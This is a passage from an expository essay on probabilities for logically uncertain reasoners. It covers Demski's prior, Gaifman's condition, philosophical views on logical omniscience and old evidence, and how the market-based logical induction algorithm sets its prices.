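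No program can run this process exactly, because no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski therefore approximates P(A) with a program that builds one random theory after another, ending each one when it draws A or "not A". While building the nth theory, the program spends n units of time after each draw looking for a contradiction, and removes the latest sentence if it finds one. Any given contradiction takes a finite time to find, so undetected ones become rarer as n grows. The share of theories that end with A converges to P(A).

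*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a later variant that draws random computer programs instead of sentences. A single short program can print infinitely many sentences, such as all of PA's induction axioms.

*Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, Jeremy Hahn's note from a December 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an odd side effect of favouring short sentences, which Hahn credits Paul Christiano with noticing. Suppose there are 10¹⁰⁰ logically unrelated claims, and the reasoner learns only that exactly 90 percent of them are true. Each claim should then have a probability of about 0.9. But Demski's process is equally likely to draw a claim or its negation, so about half of the claims it settles first are false. After about 2 × 10⁹⁹ claims, it has reached the limit on false claims and must make the rest true. The claims with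 the shortest descriptions tend to come first, so they get a probability of about 0.5. Hahn points out that the process in effect assigns high probability to simple cases being exceptions to broad statistical trends.

### Gaifman's condition

Demski acknowledges another limitation. In his prior, the probability of a universal claim does not approach 1 as the reasoner sees more and more instances of it. Gaifman's 1964 work contains a condition that requires this kind of learning:

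P(every number passes) = the limit, as n grows, of P(0, 1, …, n all pass).

For example, let the test be whether the nth swan someone observes is white. Suppose "all the swans are white" has probability 0.2, and the probability that the first n are all white falls towards 0.2 as n grows, as the condition requires. When the probability for the first n is down to 0.25, seeing n white swans raises the probability of the universal claim to 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. In the limit it rises to 1. If the probability for the first n never fell below 0.4, no number of white swans could raise the probability of the universal claim above 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

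In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues combine Gaifman's condition with a requirement that possible sentences have positive probability. They need both because a universal claim that starts with probability 0 stays at 0 however much evidence supports it. They name the second requirement after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who held that an event singled out in advance will not happen if its probability is zero.

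The strongest version of that requirement, that every consistent sentence has positive probability, conflicts with Gaifman's condition. For each number n, PA proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. A coherent assignment over PA therefore gives probability 1 to any finite conjunction of these statements. Gaifman's condition then requires probability 1 for Con(PA), the statement that no number codes such a proof. Its negation therefore has probability 0, although it is consistent with PA.

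Hutter and colleagues therefore require positive probability only for sentences that hold in some structure where every false universal claim has a counterexample that the language can name. Structures where Con(PA) fails do not qualify, because their counterexamples to Con(PA) are extra elements that no numeral names. Some probabilities satisfy both this weaker requirement and Gaifman's condition. One way to construct them is to choose, for each sentence on the list, a suitable structure in which it holds, and then average over the chosen structures with positive weights.

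Mercier and colleagues prove that only one coherent assignment over PA satisfies Gaifman's condition, the one that gives every true sentence probability 1 and every false sentence probability 0. The proof is by induction on the complexity of sentences. PA settles every claim that a finite computation can check, so coherence already gives these claims probability 1 or 0. If a universal claim about them is true, all its instances have probability 1, so by Gaifman's condition the claim does too. If it is false, at least one instance has probability 0, so the claim does too. The same reasoning extends to sentences with two layers of "for every" and "there is", then three, and so on.

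Such an assignment is not even limit-computable. Every limit-computable assignment can be defined in the language of arithmetic, but Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula in that language can define the set of true arithmetical sentences. The condition also no longer describes learning. A coherent reasoner who is certain of PA is already certain of every instance of a true universal claim, so there is nothing left to observe and the reasoner must believe the claim from the start.

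### The Sawin and Demski result

A weaker requirement is that every true universal arithmetical sentence have probability 1, but not necessarily more complicated true sentences. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, no coherent probability assignment that a program can approximate meets even this requirement.

One can prove this by repeating the earlier argument with a more powerful machine. Suppose that a limit-computable assignment P is coherent over PA and gives every true universal sentence probability 1. Imagine a machine with an oracle that correctly reports whether any given program ever stops. The machine can use the oracle to find out when the estimates of a sentence's probability will never again change by more than a given amount, so it can compute P to any precision. It can then go through all sentences as before and compute a completion of PA that contains every true universal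 sentence.

Now let q be a program for this machine that looks up "q outputs 0" in the completion and does the opposite. A finite run of q uses only finitely many of the oracle's reports. PA proves every report that a program stops, and the completion contains every report that a program never stops, because these are true universal sentences. The completion therefore contains the correct statement of what q outputs, which leads to the same contradiction as before.

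Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in July 2013 that a reasoner cannot avoid the problem just by being less coherent. Their result concerns Π2 sentences, which have the form "for every x there is a y such that…", where a computer can check the rest for any given x and y. P ≠ NP is one example. According to the summary in MIRI's *New report* (2014), if a reasoner becomes certain of every true universal sentence, then, given some plausible coherence properties, its limiting probabilities for some short, true Π2 sentences are arbitrarily low.

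A self-referring sentence shows how this can happen. Suppose a program's estimates converge for every sentence, and converge to 1 for every true universal sentence. Gödel's methods give a Π2 sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "for every k and N, some estimate for S after the Nth is below 1/k". So S is true exactly when the estimates for S keep coming arbitrarily close to 0.

1. Suppose S is false. Then there are some k and N such that every estimate for S after the Nth is at least 1/k.
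2. That last statement, for those particular values of k and N, is a true universal sentence, so its probability converges to 1.
3. The statement implies "not S", so the probability of S converges to 0.
4. The estimates for S must then fall below 1/k, which contradicts step 1. So S is true, and its probability converges to 0.

The argument uses coherence only in step 3, where a sentence that contradicts a certainty must have probability 0, so weakening the other laws of probability does not help. S is true, so PA does not refute it, and a limiting probability of 0 violates non-dogmatism. Four properties therefore cannot all hold: a program can approximate the probabilities, they satisfy the part of coherence used in step 3, true universal sentences get probability 1, and only refutable sentences get probability 0.

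Hutter and colleagues give up the first property. No program can approximate their prior, even with unlimited time, as Garrabrant and colleagues note, so it can serve only as an ideal. Demski gives up certainty about true universal sentences. If his process starts from PA, the probability of Con(PA) stays below 1, because some of the random theories contain the negation of Con(PA). Logical inductors, which are also approximable and non-dogmatic, give up the same certainty. Further computation from PA's axioms never removes the doubt about Con(PA), though the doubt may be small.

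## Probabilities for a reasoner who has not yet found the proof

The time a reasoner has determines which mathematical sentences are hard to assign probabilities to. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) contrasts a program that has unlimited time with one that has a deadline. The first may revise its probability for a sentence forever, and only the value it converges to matters. Provable and refutable sentences are then easy, because the program can give every sentence probability 1/2 until it finds a proof or disproof. Only the independent sentences are hard, and Demski's random theories address those.

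Decidable sentences also become hard when the program has a deadline. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues require the program to give a probability for the Nth sentence on a list within a time that depends on N. A proof or disproof of "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is 7" exists, but the program does not have time to find it and must give a probability anyway.

A method that handles deadlines may still fail on independent sentences, which can be neither proved nor refuted. The algorithm in the 2015 paper assigns a probability to each sentence only once. To give it more time on a sentence A, one can ask about "not not A", then A with four "not"s, and so on, since these longer versions come later on the list and have later deadlines. The probabilities approach 1 if A is provable and 0 if A is refutable. If A is independent, it is not clear whether they converge.

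Philosophers and statisticians had been discussing reasoners with too little time since 1950. Most of their proposals keep the laws of probability but replace "A logically implies B" with a condition that a limited reasoner can check.

### The cost of thinking

The statistician I. J. Good made an early proposal of this kind in 1950. Coherence requires equal probabilities for all equivalent sentences, but Good required them only once the reasoner has seen that the sentences are equivalent. He later called probabilities that change through thought alone "evolving" or "dynamic", and applied the idea to computer chess. The rules of chess already determine whether a position is a win, a draw or a loss with best play, yet a program's estimate of its chances changes as it examines more moves. Similarly, someone may give each possible value of a far digit of pi a probability of 1/10 until they have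 calculated the digit, and must then give the calculated value probability 1.

In 1967, Leonard Savage criticised his own theory using the example of a remote digit of pi. Someone who has to bet on the digit must compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to a paradox, but could not prove it. One difficulty is that deciding whether a calculation is worth its cost takes another calculation, with its own cost. Savage proposed no replacement for "logically implies", so he left the problem of the digit unsolved.

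### Worlds the reasoner has not ruled out

Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 to treat as possible every world that a person has not yet ruled out. Some of these "personally possible" worlds are impossible worlds, which contradict logic in a way the person has not noticed. In one such world, the axioms of arithmetic are true but there are only finitely many primes. Euclid's proof rules this world out, but only for people who have followed it or learned of its result.

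For Hacking, the fact that A implies B constrains the probabilities only of people who know it. Someone may know A and know "if A then B" without having inferred B, and a world where B is false is still possible for that person. All ten values of a digit far into pi's decimal expansion are possible in this sense, so Hacking's rule permits a probability of 1/10 for each.

Pettigrew developed this proposal into a full theory in 2021. Its central rule is that a person's probabilities must be a weighted average of the worlds still open to that person, where each world gives a true sentence the value 1 and a false one the value 0. Consider three sentences about the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi:

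- A: the digit is 7.
- B: the digit is 8.
- C: the digit is 7 or 8.

Someone who has not noticed any connection between A, B and C has eight open worlds, one for each way of making the three sentences true or false. Any three probabilities are acceptable, even 0.1 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.05 for C. Noticing that C is true exactly when A or B is true removes four of the worlds. C must now be at least as probable as A and as B, and at most as probable as the two added together, so if A and B stay at 0.1, C must lie between 0.1 and 0.2. Noticing that the digit cannot be both 7 and 8 removes the world where A and B are both true, so C must have probability exactly 0.2.

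Pettigrew supports the rule with a Dutch book argument restricted to open worlds and with an argument about accuracy. A common measure of inaccuracy is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth values. Suppose that only the last three worlds are open and someone still holds probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05. Changing these to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1 would reduce the inaccuracy by 0.0075 in each of the three worlds. If all eight worlds were open, no change would reduce it in every world, so the accuracy argument would give no reason to change the original numbers.

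Sinan Dogramaci objects that such a rule is empty, because for any logical truth there could be someone who has not ruled out that it is false. Pettigrew replies that this shows only that no logical truth requires certainty from everyone. A logic teacher who has verified "if p implies q, then not-q implies not-p" many times has ruled out every world where it is false, and would be irrational to be less than certain of it.

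Hacking also argued that the rule does not excuse people who never bother to reason, using a theorem that Good published in 1967. Roughly, a person who will use new information sensibly should never expect to do worse by receiving it for free. If the information has a cost, it is worth getting when the expected benefit is greater. Suppose someone offers $100 for naming a particular digit of pi. A guess is worth $10 on average and a calculation is worth $100, so it is worth paying up to $90 for the calculation. Guessing is irrational for the thousandth digit, which a computer can find almost at once, but it is the best anyone can do for the 10¹⁰⁰th, which no one can calculate. This answers Savage's question in simple cases, but it assumes that the person can work out the costs and benefits without effort.

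Jens Christian Bjerring and Mattias Skipper object instead that Hacking's account leaves out what people can and cannot infer with the resources they have. The rule describes how to respond after ruling out a world, but takes the reasoning that rules it out as given. Pettigrew accepts this and regards their work as a complement to his own.

Haim Gaifman, whose 1964 theorem describes the coherent assignments, turned to limited reasoners in 2004. He limits the set of sentences instead of adding impossible worlds. The laws of probability apply within a finite collection of sentences and their combinations, given the implications among them that the reasoner has worked out. A collection might contain just the ten sentences that each give a possible value for a far digit of pi, and the information that exactly one of them is true. The laws then allow a probability of 1/10 for each. If the collection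 also contained every step of the calculation, the laws would require probability 1 for the correct sentence, but nobody could write down such a collection for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit.

### A formula that passes a check

David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, gave an example of logical learning in a comment on Yuan's post. Someone has worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a truncated cone, in terms of its height h and the radii R and r of its two ends. When R = r, the shape is a cylinder, and the formula gives the correct area. The person is now 50 percent confident in the formula. A friend then points out that when h = 0, the cone flattens into a ring, and the formula gives the correct area for that too.

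A correct formula is certain to pass this second check. Suppose the person had also given a probability of 0.1 to the formula being wrong and passing anyway. The open worlds then fall into three groups: correct and passing (0.5), wrong and passing (0.1), and wrong and failing (0.4). The friend's remark removes the last group, so the new probability that the formula is correct is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83.

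The result depends heavily on how likely wrong formulas are to pass. In the calculation above, a wrong formula has a one-in-five chance of passing. If every wrong formula were certain to pass, the calculation would be 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, and the person would learn nothing from the checks. The correct formula is π(R + r)√((R − r)² + h²), but the wrong formula π(R + r)(R − r + h) also passes both checks, since it gives 2πrh for the cylinder and π(R² − r²) for the ring.

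A coherent reasoner who was certain of the axioms of geometry would have known from the start whether the formula was correct, and could have learned nothing from the friend. If the formula is correct, all the worlds that made up the other 0.5 were impossible.

Corfield also quotes the topologist John Morgan, who said that experts had no consensus on whether the Poincaré conjecture was true until William Thurston proposed the broader geometrization conjecture, which implies it. Thurston's evidence had no direct bearing on the Poincaré conjecture, yet most experts came to believe both. Morgan called this paradoxical, but the laws of probability require it of anyone who knows about the implication. If they become 90 percent confident in geometrization, they must be at least 90 percent confident in the Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman later proved both.

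### Old evidence

The cone example resembles a well-known problem about evidence in science. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In November 1915 Einstein found that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists regarded this as strong support for his theory. But the usual rule for learning from evidence gives it no support at all. Let H be the theory and E the evidence. Bayes' theorem states that

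P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E).

If physicists are already certain of E, then P(E) and P(E|H) are both 1, so P(H|E) equals P(H). The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this problem of old evidence in 1980.

In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Daniel Garber proposed that confidence in the theory rose because of a logical discovery, that H implies E. Similarly, the person with the cone formula already knew the area of a ring and learned only that the formula gives it.

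To make room for such discoveries, Garber treats "H implies E" as a simple sentence with a probability of its own. He links this sentence to H and E by assigning probability 0 to the case where H is true, H implies E, and E is false. The classical conditional "if H then E" would not work here, because it is true whenever E is true. Someone certain of E would already be certain of the conditional, and could learn nothing from it.

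Garber's reasoner still has to recognise every implication that depends only on "and", "or", "not" and "if", but can remain uncertain about implications that depend on the meaning of mathematical terms. "The 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is 7" and "PA implies that the digit is 7" are both simple sentences in this scheme, and both can have a probability of 1/10. A reasoner who is certain of PA's axioms and then learns the second sentence must become certain of the first. However, Garber's reasoner must be certain of Peirce's law before drawing up a truth table, so Pettigrew's first-year student would still count as irrational.

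Under this scheme, a logical discovery can raise confidence in a theory, but it won't always do so. Suppose physicists are certain of E and divide their confidence among the four remaining cases as follows.

| | H implies E | H does not imply E |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| H is false | 0.2 | 0.4 |

H starts with probability 0.4. Learning that H implies E leaves only the first column, which raises the probability of H to 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. If we swap the two numbers in the top row, H still starts at 0.4, but learning that H implies E lowers it to 0.1 / 0.3, or about 0.33. Garber's requirement allows both sets of numbers.

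Later versions add conditions to ensure that the probability of H increases, and allow H to explain E without strictly implying it. Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson published one version in 2015 and Jan Sprenger another. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these solutions are either unsound or poorly motivated. Colin Howson's *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017) argues that no approach of this type can solve the problem, and that the standard theory already has a straightforward answer.

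In 1990 Ellery Eells defended the general idea while criticising Garber's arguments for it. He dropped the assumption that scientists are logically omniscient about the propositions they consider, and counted the discovery of a logical relation as new evidence. He therefore replaced "A implies B" with "the reasoner has discovered that A implies B". A distant digit of pi can then keep an intermediate probability until someone derives it. Eells also distinguished several problems of old evidence, and logical learning does not solve all of them. It can explain why Einstein became more confident in general relativity in November 1915, but not why Mercury's orbit still supports the theory for a physicist today who learned both the orbit and the derivation years ago.

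### Does rationality require logical omniscience?

Some philosophers think that coherence needs no weakening, because it describes ideal rationality, and people can fall short of an ideal without deserving blame. Declan Smithies argued in 2015 that everyone has reason to be certain of every logical truth, including those they cannot recognise. On this view, rationality requires omniscience about logic but not about empirical matters, for which a person may lack evidence. Michael Titelbaum has defended the related claim that mistakes about what rationality requires are failures of rationality. If he is right and rationality requires coherence, a person who believes that some incoherent probabilities are acceptable is failing to be rational, however hard the error is to spot.

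This position has a good explanation of why finishing a truth table is an improvement. The student becomes certain of something there was already conclusive reason to believe. If the student's initial doubt was perfectly rational, it is harder to say what was wrong with it.

The main reply is that someone who is completely certain of a theorem should be willing to stake a house on it to win a penny. David Christensen used a bet of this kind to show how odd it would be for ordinary people to be certain of everything they have proved. People who have just finished a long proof know that they sometimes make mistakes, so the bet would be reckless even if the theorem were true. Smithies can answer that an ideal reasoner makes no mistakes. But then the ideal is a poor guide for people who do, because someone who imitates it by becoming certain of one value for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi will probably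 choose the wrong value.

Dogramaci goes further and argues that the requirement is indefensible on any interpretation of "ideally rational". He holds that people have to respond to a logical fact only when they know it is one. Pettigrew's account leaves more room for Smithies's view. By Good's theorem, a being that could reason instantly and without using any resources should learn every logical truth that might affect its decisions. It would still need resources to make observations, so it need not know every empirical fact. This gives the contrast Smithies wants between logic and experience, but only for beings with no limits on their reasoning.

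Another defence of the standard theory denies that people are ignorant of logical truths. Schwarz (2026) gives the example of someone who says "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit" but knows that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature. This person is unsure only about the Fahrenheit scale. Robert Stalnaker proposed that ignorance of mathematics is likewise ignorance about what sentences express, and that people store their knowledge in separate fragments. Bjerring and Tang (2023) argue in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* that even together these two ideas fail to reconcile the standard theory with ordinary ignorance.

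Schwarz accepts that some cases are about words, but not the hard ones. He explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b equals 10a + b, or 9a + (a + b), and 9a is divisible by 3. She already knew every fact he mentioned, including what the words meant. Fragments don't fully explain such cases either, because a person may easily combine two or three facts but fail to combine seven or eight. Schwarz thinks a good theory would describe how people store and retrieve information, but he is unsure whether a simple one exists. *From Potential to Actual Knowledge* (2025) takes a more formal approach, modifying the logic of knowledge and probability so that it no longer implies logical omniscience.

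An account of memory might explain why someone misses a checkmate, but it would be less help in explaining why someone doesn't know the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. The calculation is so long that even a person with perfect recall would have to guess.

### What number to hold before the proof

These weaker rules all specify when a logical fact begins to constrain a person's probabilities, but not what the probabilities should be before then. Garrabrant and colleagues object in *Logical Induction* that relaxing coherence until someone proves an implication still leaves open how to assign probabilities while the implication is only suspected.

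Suppose one person gives each possible value of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi a probability of 1/10, while another, for no particular reason, gives 0.91 to 7 and 0.01 to each of the other nine values. Both know that the digit has exactly one value, and both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so both people satisfy the rules of Good, Hacking, Garber, Gaifman and Pettigrew. The rules also do not favour either 0.1 or 0.3 as the probability, in the cone example, that the formula is wrong and still passes. If the person had chosen 0.3 instead of 0.1, the final confidence would have been 0.5 / 0.8, or about 63 percent. Corfield thought that the source of a mathematician's reasoned confidence in a conjecture was one of the most interesting questions in this field.

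"The digit is 7" should get probability 1/10 because about a tenth of the digits that people have computed are 7s, and nobody has found a pattern that would predict the later ones. This evidence comes from sentences of the same kind whose proofs the reasoner has already seen. It is a better reason than treating the ten values alike because there is no reason to prefer one, since someone could just as well treat "the digit is 7" and "the digit is not 7" alike and give each 1/2. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the demand for learning from proved sentences in this way back at least to Savage's 1967 paper.

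The person who gives 0.91 to 7 may be lucky with a single digit, but will lose steadily by pricing many distant digits this way. Anyone who sells this person tickets on 7 for 91 cents each gains about 81 cents per ticket on average. The seller only has to notice that the price is too high on average and keep selling. Hacking and Eells had both called for a weaker version of the Dutch book condition. A condition that rules out unlimited profits from simple strategies like this one would exclude 0.91 as a standing price without requiring anyone to know the digits.

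## How a logical inductor sets its probabilities

Garrabrant and colleagues based logical induction on a condition that rules out unlimited profits from simple betting strategies. They started from a list of seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner with limited time, such as good calibration and no extreme beliefs without proof. They designed their method around only two of these: a computer can run it, and nobody can in practice make a Dutch book against it. They then proved that ten of the others follow.

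A logical inductor sets its probabilities by simulating a market. In 2012, Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock similarly used a prediction market as a learning algorithm for ordinary events. In logical induction, the market covers every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about the market's own prices.

### Markets and deductive processes

A market is a program that gives every sentence a price, which is a fraction from 0 to 1, on each day n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The days are numbered steps, and each can take as long as the program needs. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 0.75 means that the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 75 percent and will buy or sell shares in it at 75 cents each.

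Garrabrant and colleagues picture a person filling in a large spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. The entries reflect what the person has worked out so far, not everything that follows from it. Most people know at once that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but with a long sum of 1s they have to count. Before counting, someone could reasonably enter 0.5 as the probability that the sum is even.

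A deductive process is a program that releases a finite list of sentences each day and never withdraws any. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. Every theorem eventually appears, but one whose shortest proof has 10¹⁰⁰ characters does not appear until day 10¹⁰⁰. *Logical Induction* compares the process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. A good reasoner should often assign sensible probabilities to sentences long before they reach the database.

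### Worlds, traders and net worth

A world assigns true or false to every sentence, not necessarily consistently. A world is plausible on day n if "and", "or" and "not" work in it as usual and every sentence the deductive process has released by then is true in it. These conditions are weak because they treat any sentence that begins with "for every" or "there is" as a single unit. For example, a plausible world can make "every number is less than 100" true and "200 is less than 100" false, until the deductive process releases a theorem that connects them.

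Worlds that disagree about the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi can therefore all be plausible for a very long time. Plausible worlds resemble Hacking's personally possible worlds, except that a program rules worlds out and a computer can check the result. A set of shares involves only finitely many sentences, so the computer can list every combination of truth values for them and discard those that conflict with the released theorems. If the deductive process releases exactly the theorems of PA, a world that stays plausible forever is a completion of PA.

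A trader is a betting strategy that places an order each day to buy and sell shares in finitely many sentences. For example, buying three shares at 40 cents and selling two at 30 cents costs a net 60 cents. A trader may sell shares it does not own, but it then owes $1 for each one whose sentence is true. The criterion applies only to traders that can produce the order for day n in time polynomial in n.

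Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, at 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of the first sentence, sells three of the second and sells one of the third. This costs $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47. Once the deductive process has released "1 + 1 = 2", the four shares are worth $4 in every plausible world, and the trader owes nothing on the three it sold. The trader is $1.53 ahead in worlds where Goldbach's conjecture is false, but only 53 cents ahead in worlds where it is true, because there it owes $1 on the share it sold.

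These two amounts are the trader's plausible net worths, as long as the released theorems leave both kinds of world plausible. In general, a plausible net worth is the trader's cash plus the value of its shares, minus what it owes, calculated in one plausible world.

A trader exploits a market if the trader's plausible net worths, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, are bounded below but not above. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, relative to a deductive process if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

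The lower limit excludes gamblers who win only by taking ever larger risks. Someone who starts with a $1 bet and doubles the stake after every loss comes out $1 ahead at each win, but ten losses in a row cost $1,023, and a longer run costs more. If the possible losses have no limit, this strategy does not count as exploitation, however much it wins.

The criterion is useful because so many methods of prediction count as traders, as Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the paper, explained in a comment on Yuan's post. Suppose mathematicians have some procedure for judging statements accurately before anyone proves them. Presumably some polynomial-time program can follow it and bet on the results. To avoid exploitation, the market's probabilities must eventually be at least as accurate as the mathematicians' judgments.

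The choice of polynomial time is partly a matter of convenience. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) say in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the theory, that this choice is not crucial to the definition. If traders had only about n² steps on day n, the market would take less time to run but could miss patterns that take longer to find. The polynomial-time version is still standard, and *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, uses it.

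### Two ways to exploit a market

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share every day, and the deductive process releases the theorem on day 100. By day 99 the trader has spent $49.50 on 99 shares, all of which it would lose in a world where the sentence is false. On day 100 those worlds stop being plausible, and the trader's 100 shares, which cost $50, are worth $100. Its gains then grow by 50 cents a day in every plausible world, reaching $500 by day 1,000. The trader exploits the market because its gains grow without limit while it never risks more than $49.50.

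This trader buys shares in a sentence that PA proves. The paper's second example shows that a trader can also exploit a market by buying only independent sentences. Let A and B be sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes, and suppose PA proves "A or B". For example, A could be Con(PA) and B could be "PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent". PA proves that at least one of these holds, because if PA + Con(PA) is consistent, then so is PA.

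A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Before the deductive process releases "A or B", both sentences may be false in some plausible worlds, and the trader would lose the full $5 there. Afterwards, at least one sentence is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead. A trader that can keep buying at these prices exploits the market.

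Yet neither sentence ever appears on the list of theorems. If a share paid its dollar only when the deductive process released its sentence, the trader would have spent $5 and received nothing, and the market could keep both prices forever without losing money. The criterion counts the $5 gain because it values the shares in every plausible world, even if they never pay out.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid only on proof would be a market in provability. The price of an independent sentence and the price of its negation could then both be close to 0. Under the logical induction criterion, a trader could buy a share of each at those prices and make nearly a dollar, because in every plausible world exactly one of the two is true.

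### Why orders must vary smoothly with price

Each trader submits a formula that gives the number of shares it will order at every possible set of prices. The market's program reads these formulas before it sets the day's prices, so it can calculate what each trader would order at any prices it might set.

The formulas may combine present and past prices and fixed fractions by adding, multiplying or taking the larger of two numbers. They may also divide, but must first replace any divisor smaller than 1 with 1. The size of an order built from these operations varies continuously with price, without jumps.

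One of the paper's traders trades on price differences between a sentence A and "not not A". It buys shares of the cheaper one and sells the same number of the more expensive one, and that number equals the price difference in dollars. If A costs 40 cents and "not not A" costs 60 cents, it buys 0.2 shares of A and sells 0.2 shares of "not not A". The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the trader gains 4 cents in all of them. The order shrinks smoothly to zero as the prices converge.

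Without the restriction to continuous orders, no market could satisfy the criterion. Because the market is a program and the language of PA can describe what a program outputs, Gödel's methods can produce a sentence that is true if and only if the market prices it below 50 cents on a particular day. If the price that day is 30 cents, the sentence is true and a buyer gains 70 cents a share, and if the price is 80 cents, the sentence is false and a seller gains 80 cents a share.

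If a trader could buy one share whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell one share at any other price, it would gain at least 50 cents whatever the price was. It could then exploit every market by waiting for the result of each bet and betting again on a new sentence of this kind for a later day.

A continuous trader cannot do this, because an order that changes continuously from buying to selling must pass through zero. For example, a trader could buy one share at any price up to 49 cents, sell one at any price from 51 cents, and buy 100 × (0.5 − p) shares at a price of p dollars in between, where a negative number means selling. This trader does not trade at 50 cents, so the market can choose that price and lose nothing to it. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the restriction as a limit on how precisely traders can see prices. Traders can react to a change from 49 to 51 cents, but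 their orders hardly respond to a small enough change.

A sentence that is true only when its own price is below 50 cents is false at exactly 50 cents. If the market priced every such sentence at 50 cents, a trader could gain 50 cents each time by selling one share. A logical inductor's prices for these sentences therefore settle close to 50 cents, but some are slightly below it. Those sentences are true, and the seller loses about 50 cents on each.

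### How the algorithm works

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process there is a program that satisfies the criterion. They prove this by describing how to build it. The program limits each trader's losses, combines all the traders into one, and then looks for prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing.

To limit losses, the program gives a trader a budget of b dollars. Each day it compares how much the trader's order could lose in each plausible world with how much of the budget the trader has left in that world. If the possible loss exceeds the remaining budget in any of these worlds, the program reduces the whole order until the trader can afford it. For example, if a trader has $1 left and its order could lose $4, the program carries out a quarter of the order. Once a trader has used up its budget in some plausible world, it can no longer trade.

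A budget of b dollars doesn't change the orders of a trader that would never have lost that much. An exploiting trader has limited losses by definition, so it still exploits the market if its budget is large enough.

The program next builds a list that includes every polynomial-time trader. It goes through all pairs of a trading program and a polynomial, and runs each trading program for only as many steps as the polynomial allows. The limit is necessary because there is no general way to tell whether a program runs in polynomial time. A trading program that does not produce a valid order within the limit places no order that day. Trader number k joins on day k, so the program has to simulate only finitely many traders on any one day.

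The right budget for each trader is also unknown in advance, so the program includes a copy with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on. The combined trader places 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ of the order from the copy of trader k with budget b. There are infinitely many copies, but on any given day budgets above some size have no effect on the orders, so the program can add the orders from those copies in one step. The fractions shrink fast enough that the combined trader cannot lose more than $2 in any plausible world.

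To see how the program chooses a price, suppose that only two traders bet on a certain sentence, and that their orders count equally. At price p, the first buys 0.7 − p shares and the second buys 3(0.3 − p) shares, where a negative number means selling. Together they buy

(0.7 − p) + 3(0.3 − p) = 1.6 − 4p

shares, which is zero when p = 0.4. At that price the first trader buys 0.3 shares and the second sells 0.3. If the sentence is true, the first gains 18 cents and the second loses 18 cents. If it is false, the first loses 12 cents and the second gains 12 cents. The combined trader gains nothing in either case. The price is closer to 0.3 than to 0.7 because the second trader's order changes three times as fast with the price.

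With many sentences, the program has to find all the prices together, since a trader's order for one sentence can depend on the price of another. Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that suitable prices exist. They define a procedure that adds to each price the number of shares of that sentence that the combined trader would buy, then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. Because the orders change continuously with the prices, the theorem guarantees that this procedure leaves at least one list of prices unchanged.

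For each sentence on that list, the combined trader must either not trade, buy at $1, or sell at $0, and it cannot profit in any of these cases. Oscar Cunningham gave a good short summary of the construction in the comments on Yuan's post, but it mentions only the first case. The other two can also occur. For example, if a trader buys a share at every price and nobody sells, the price has to be $1.

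The theorem does not provide a fast way to find these prices. In the example with two traders, repeating the procedure from a price of 0.5 gives 0.1, then alternates between 1 and 0 without reaching 0.4. The program instead tries one list of fractions after another. The exact solution may not consist of fractions, so on day n the program accepts any list at which the combined trader would gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in every world. Over all days, these gains add up to at most $1.

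It follows that no polynomial-time trader can exploit the market:

1. Suppose that the copy of trader k with budget b reaches a net worth of G dollars in some plausible world.
2. The combined trader receives G/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars from this copy and loses at most $2 on all the others, so its own net worth is at least G/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ − 2.
3. The combined trader's net worth is always less than $1, so G is less than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ.

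Every trader's winnings are therefore limited, but the limit can be very large. With a budget of $5, it is $98,304 for trader number 10 and about $10³² for trader number 100. This is one reason the criterion by itself guarantees little about the market's early prices.

### How losses move the prices

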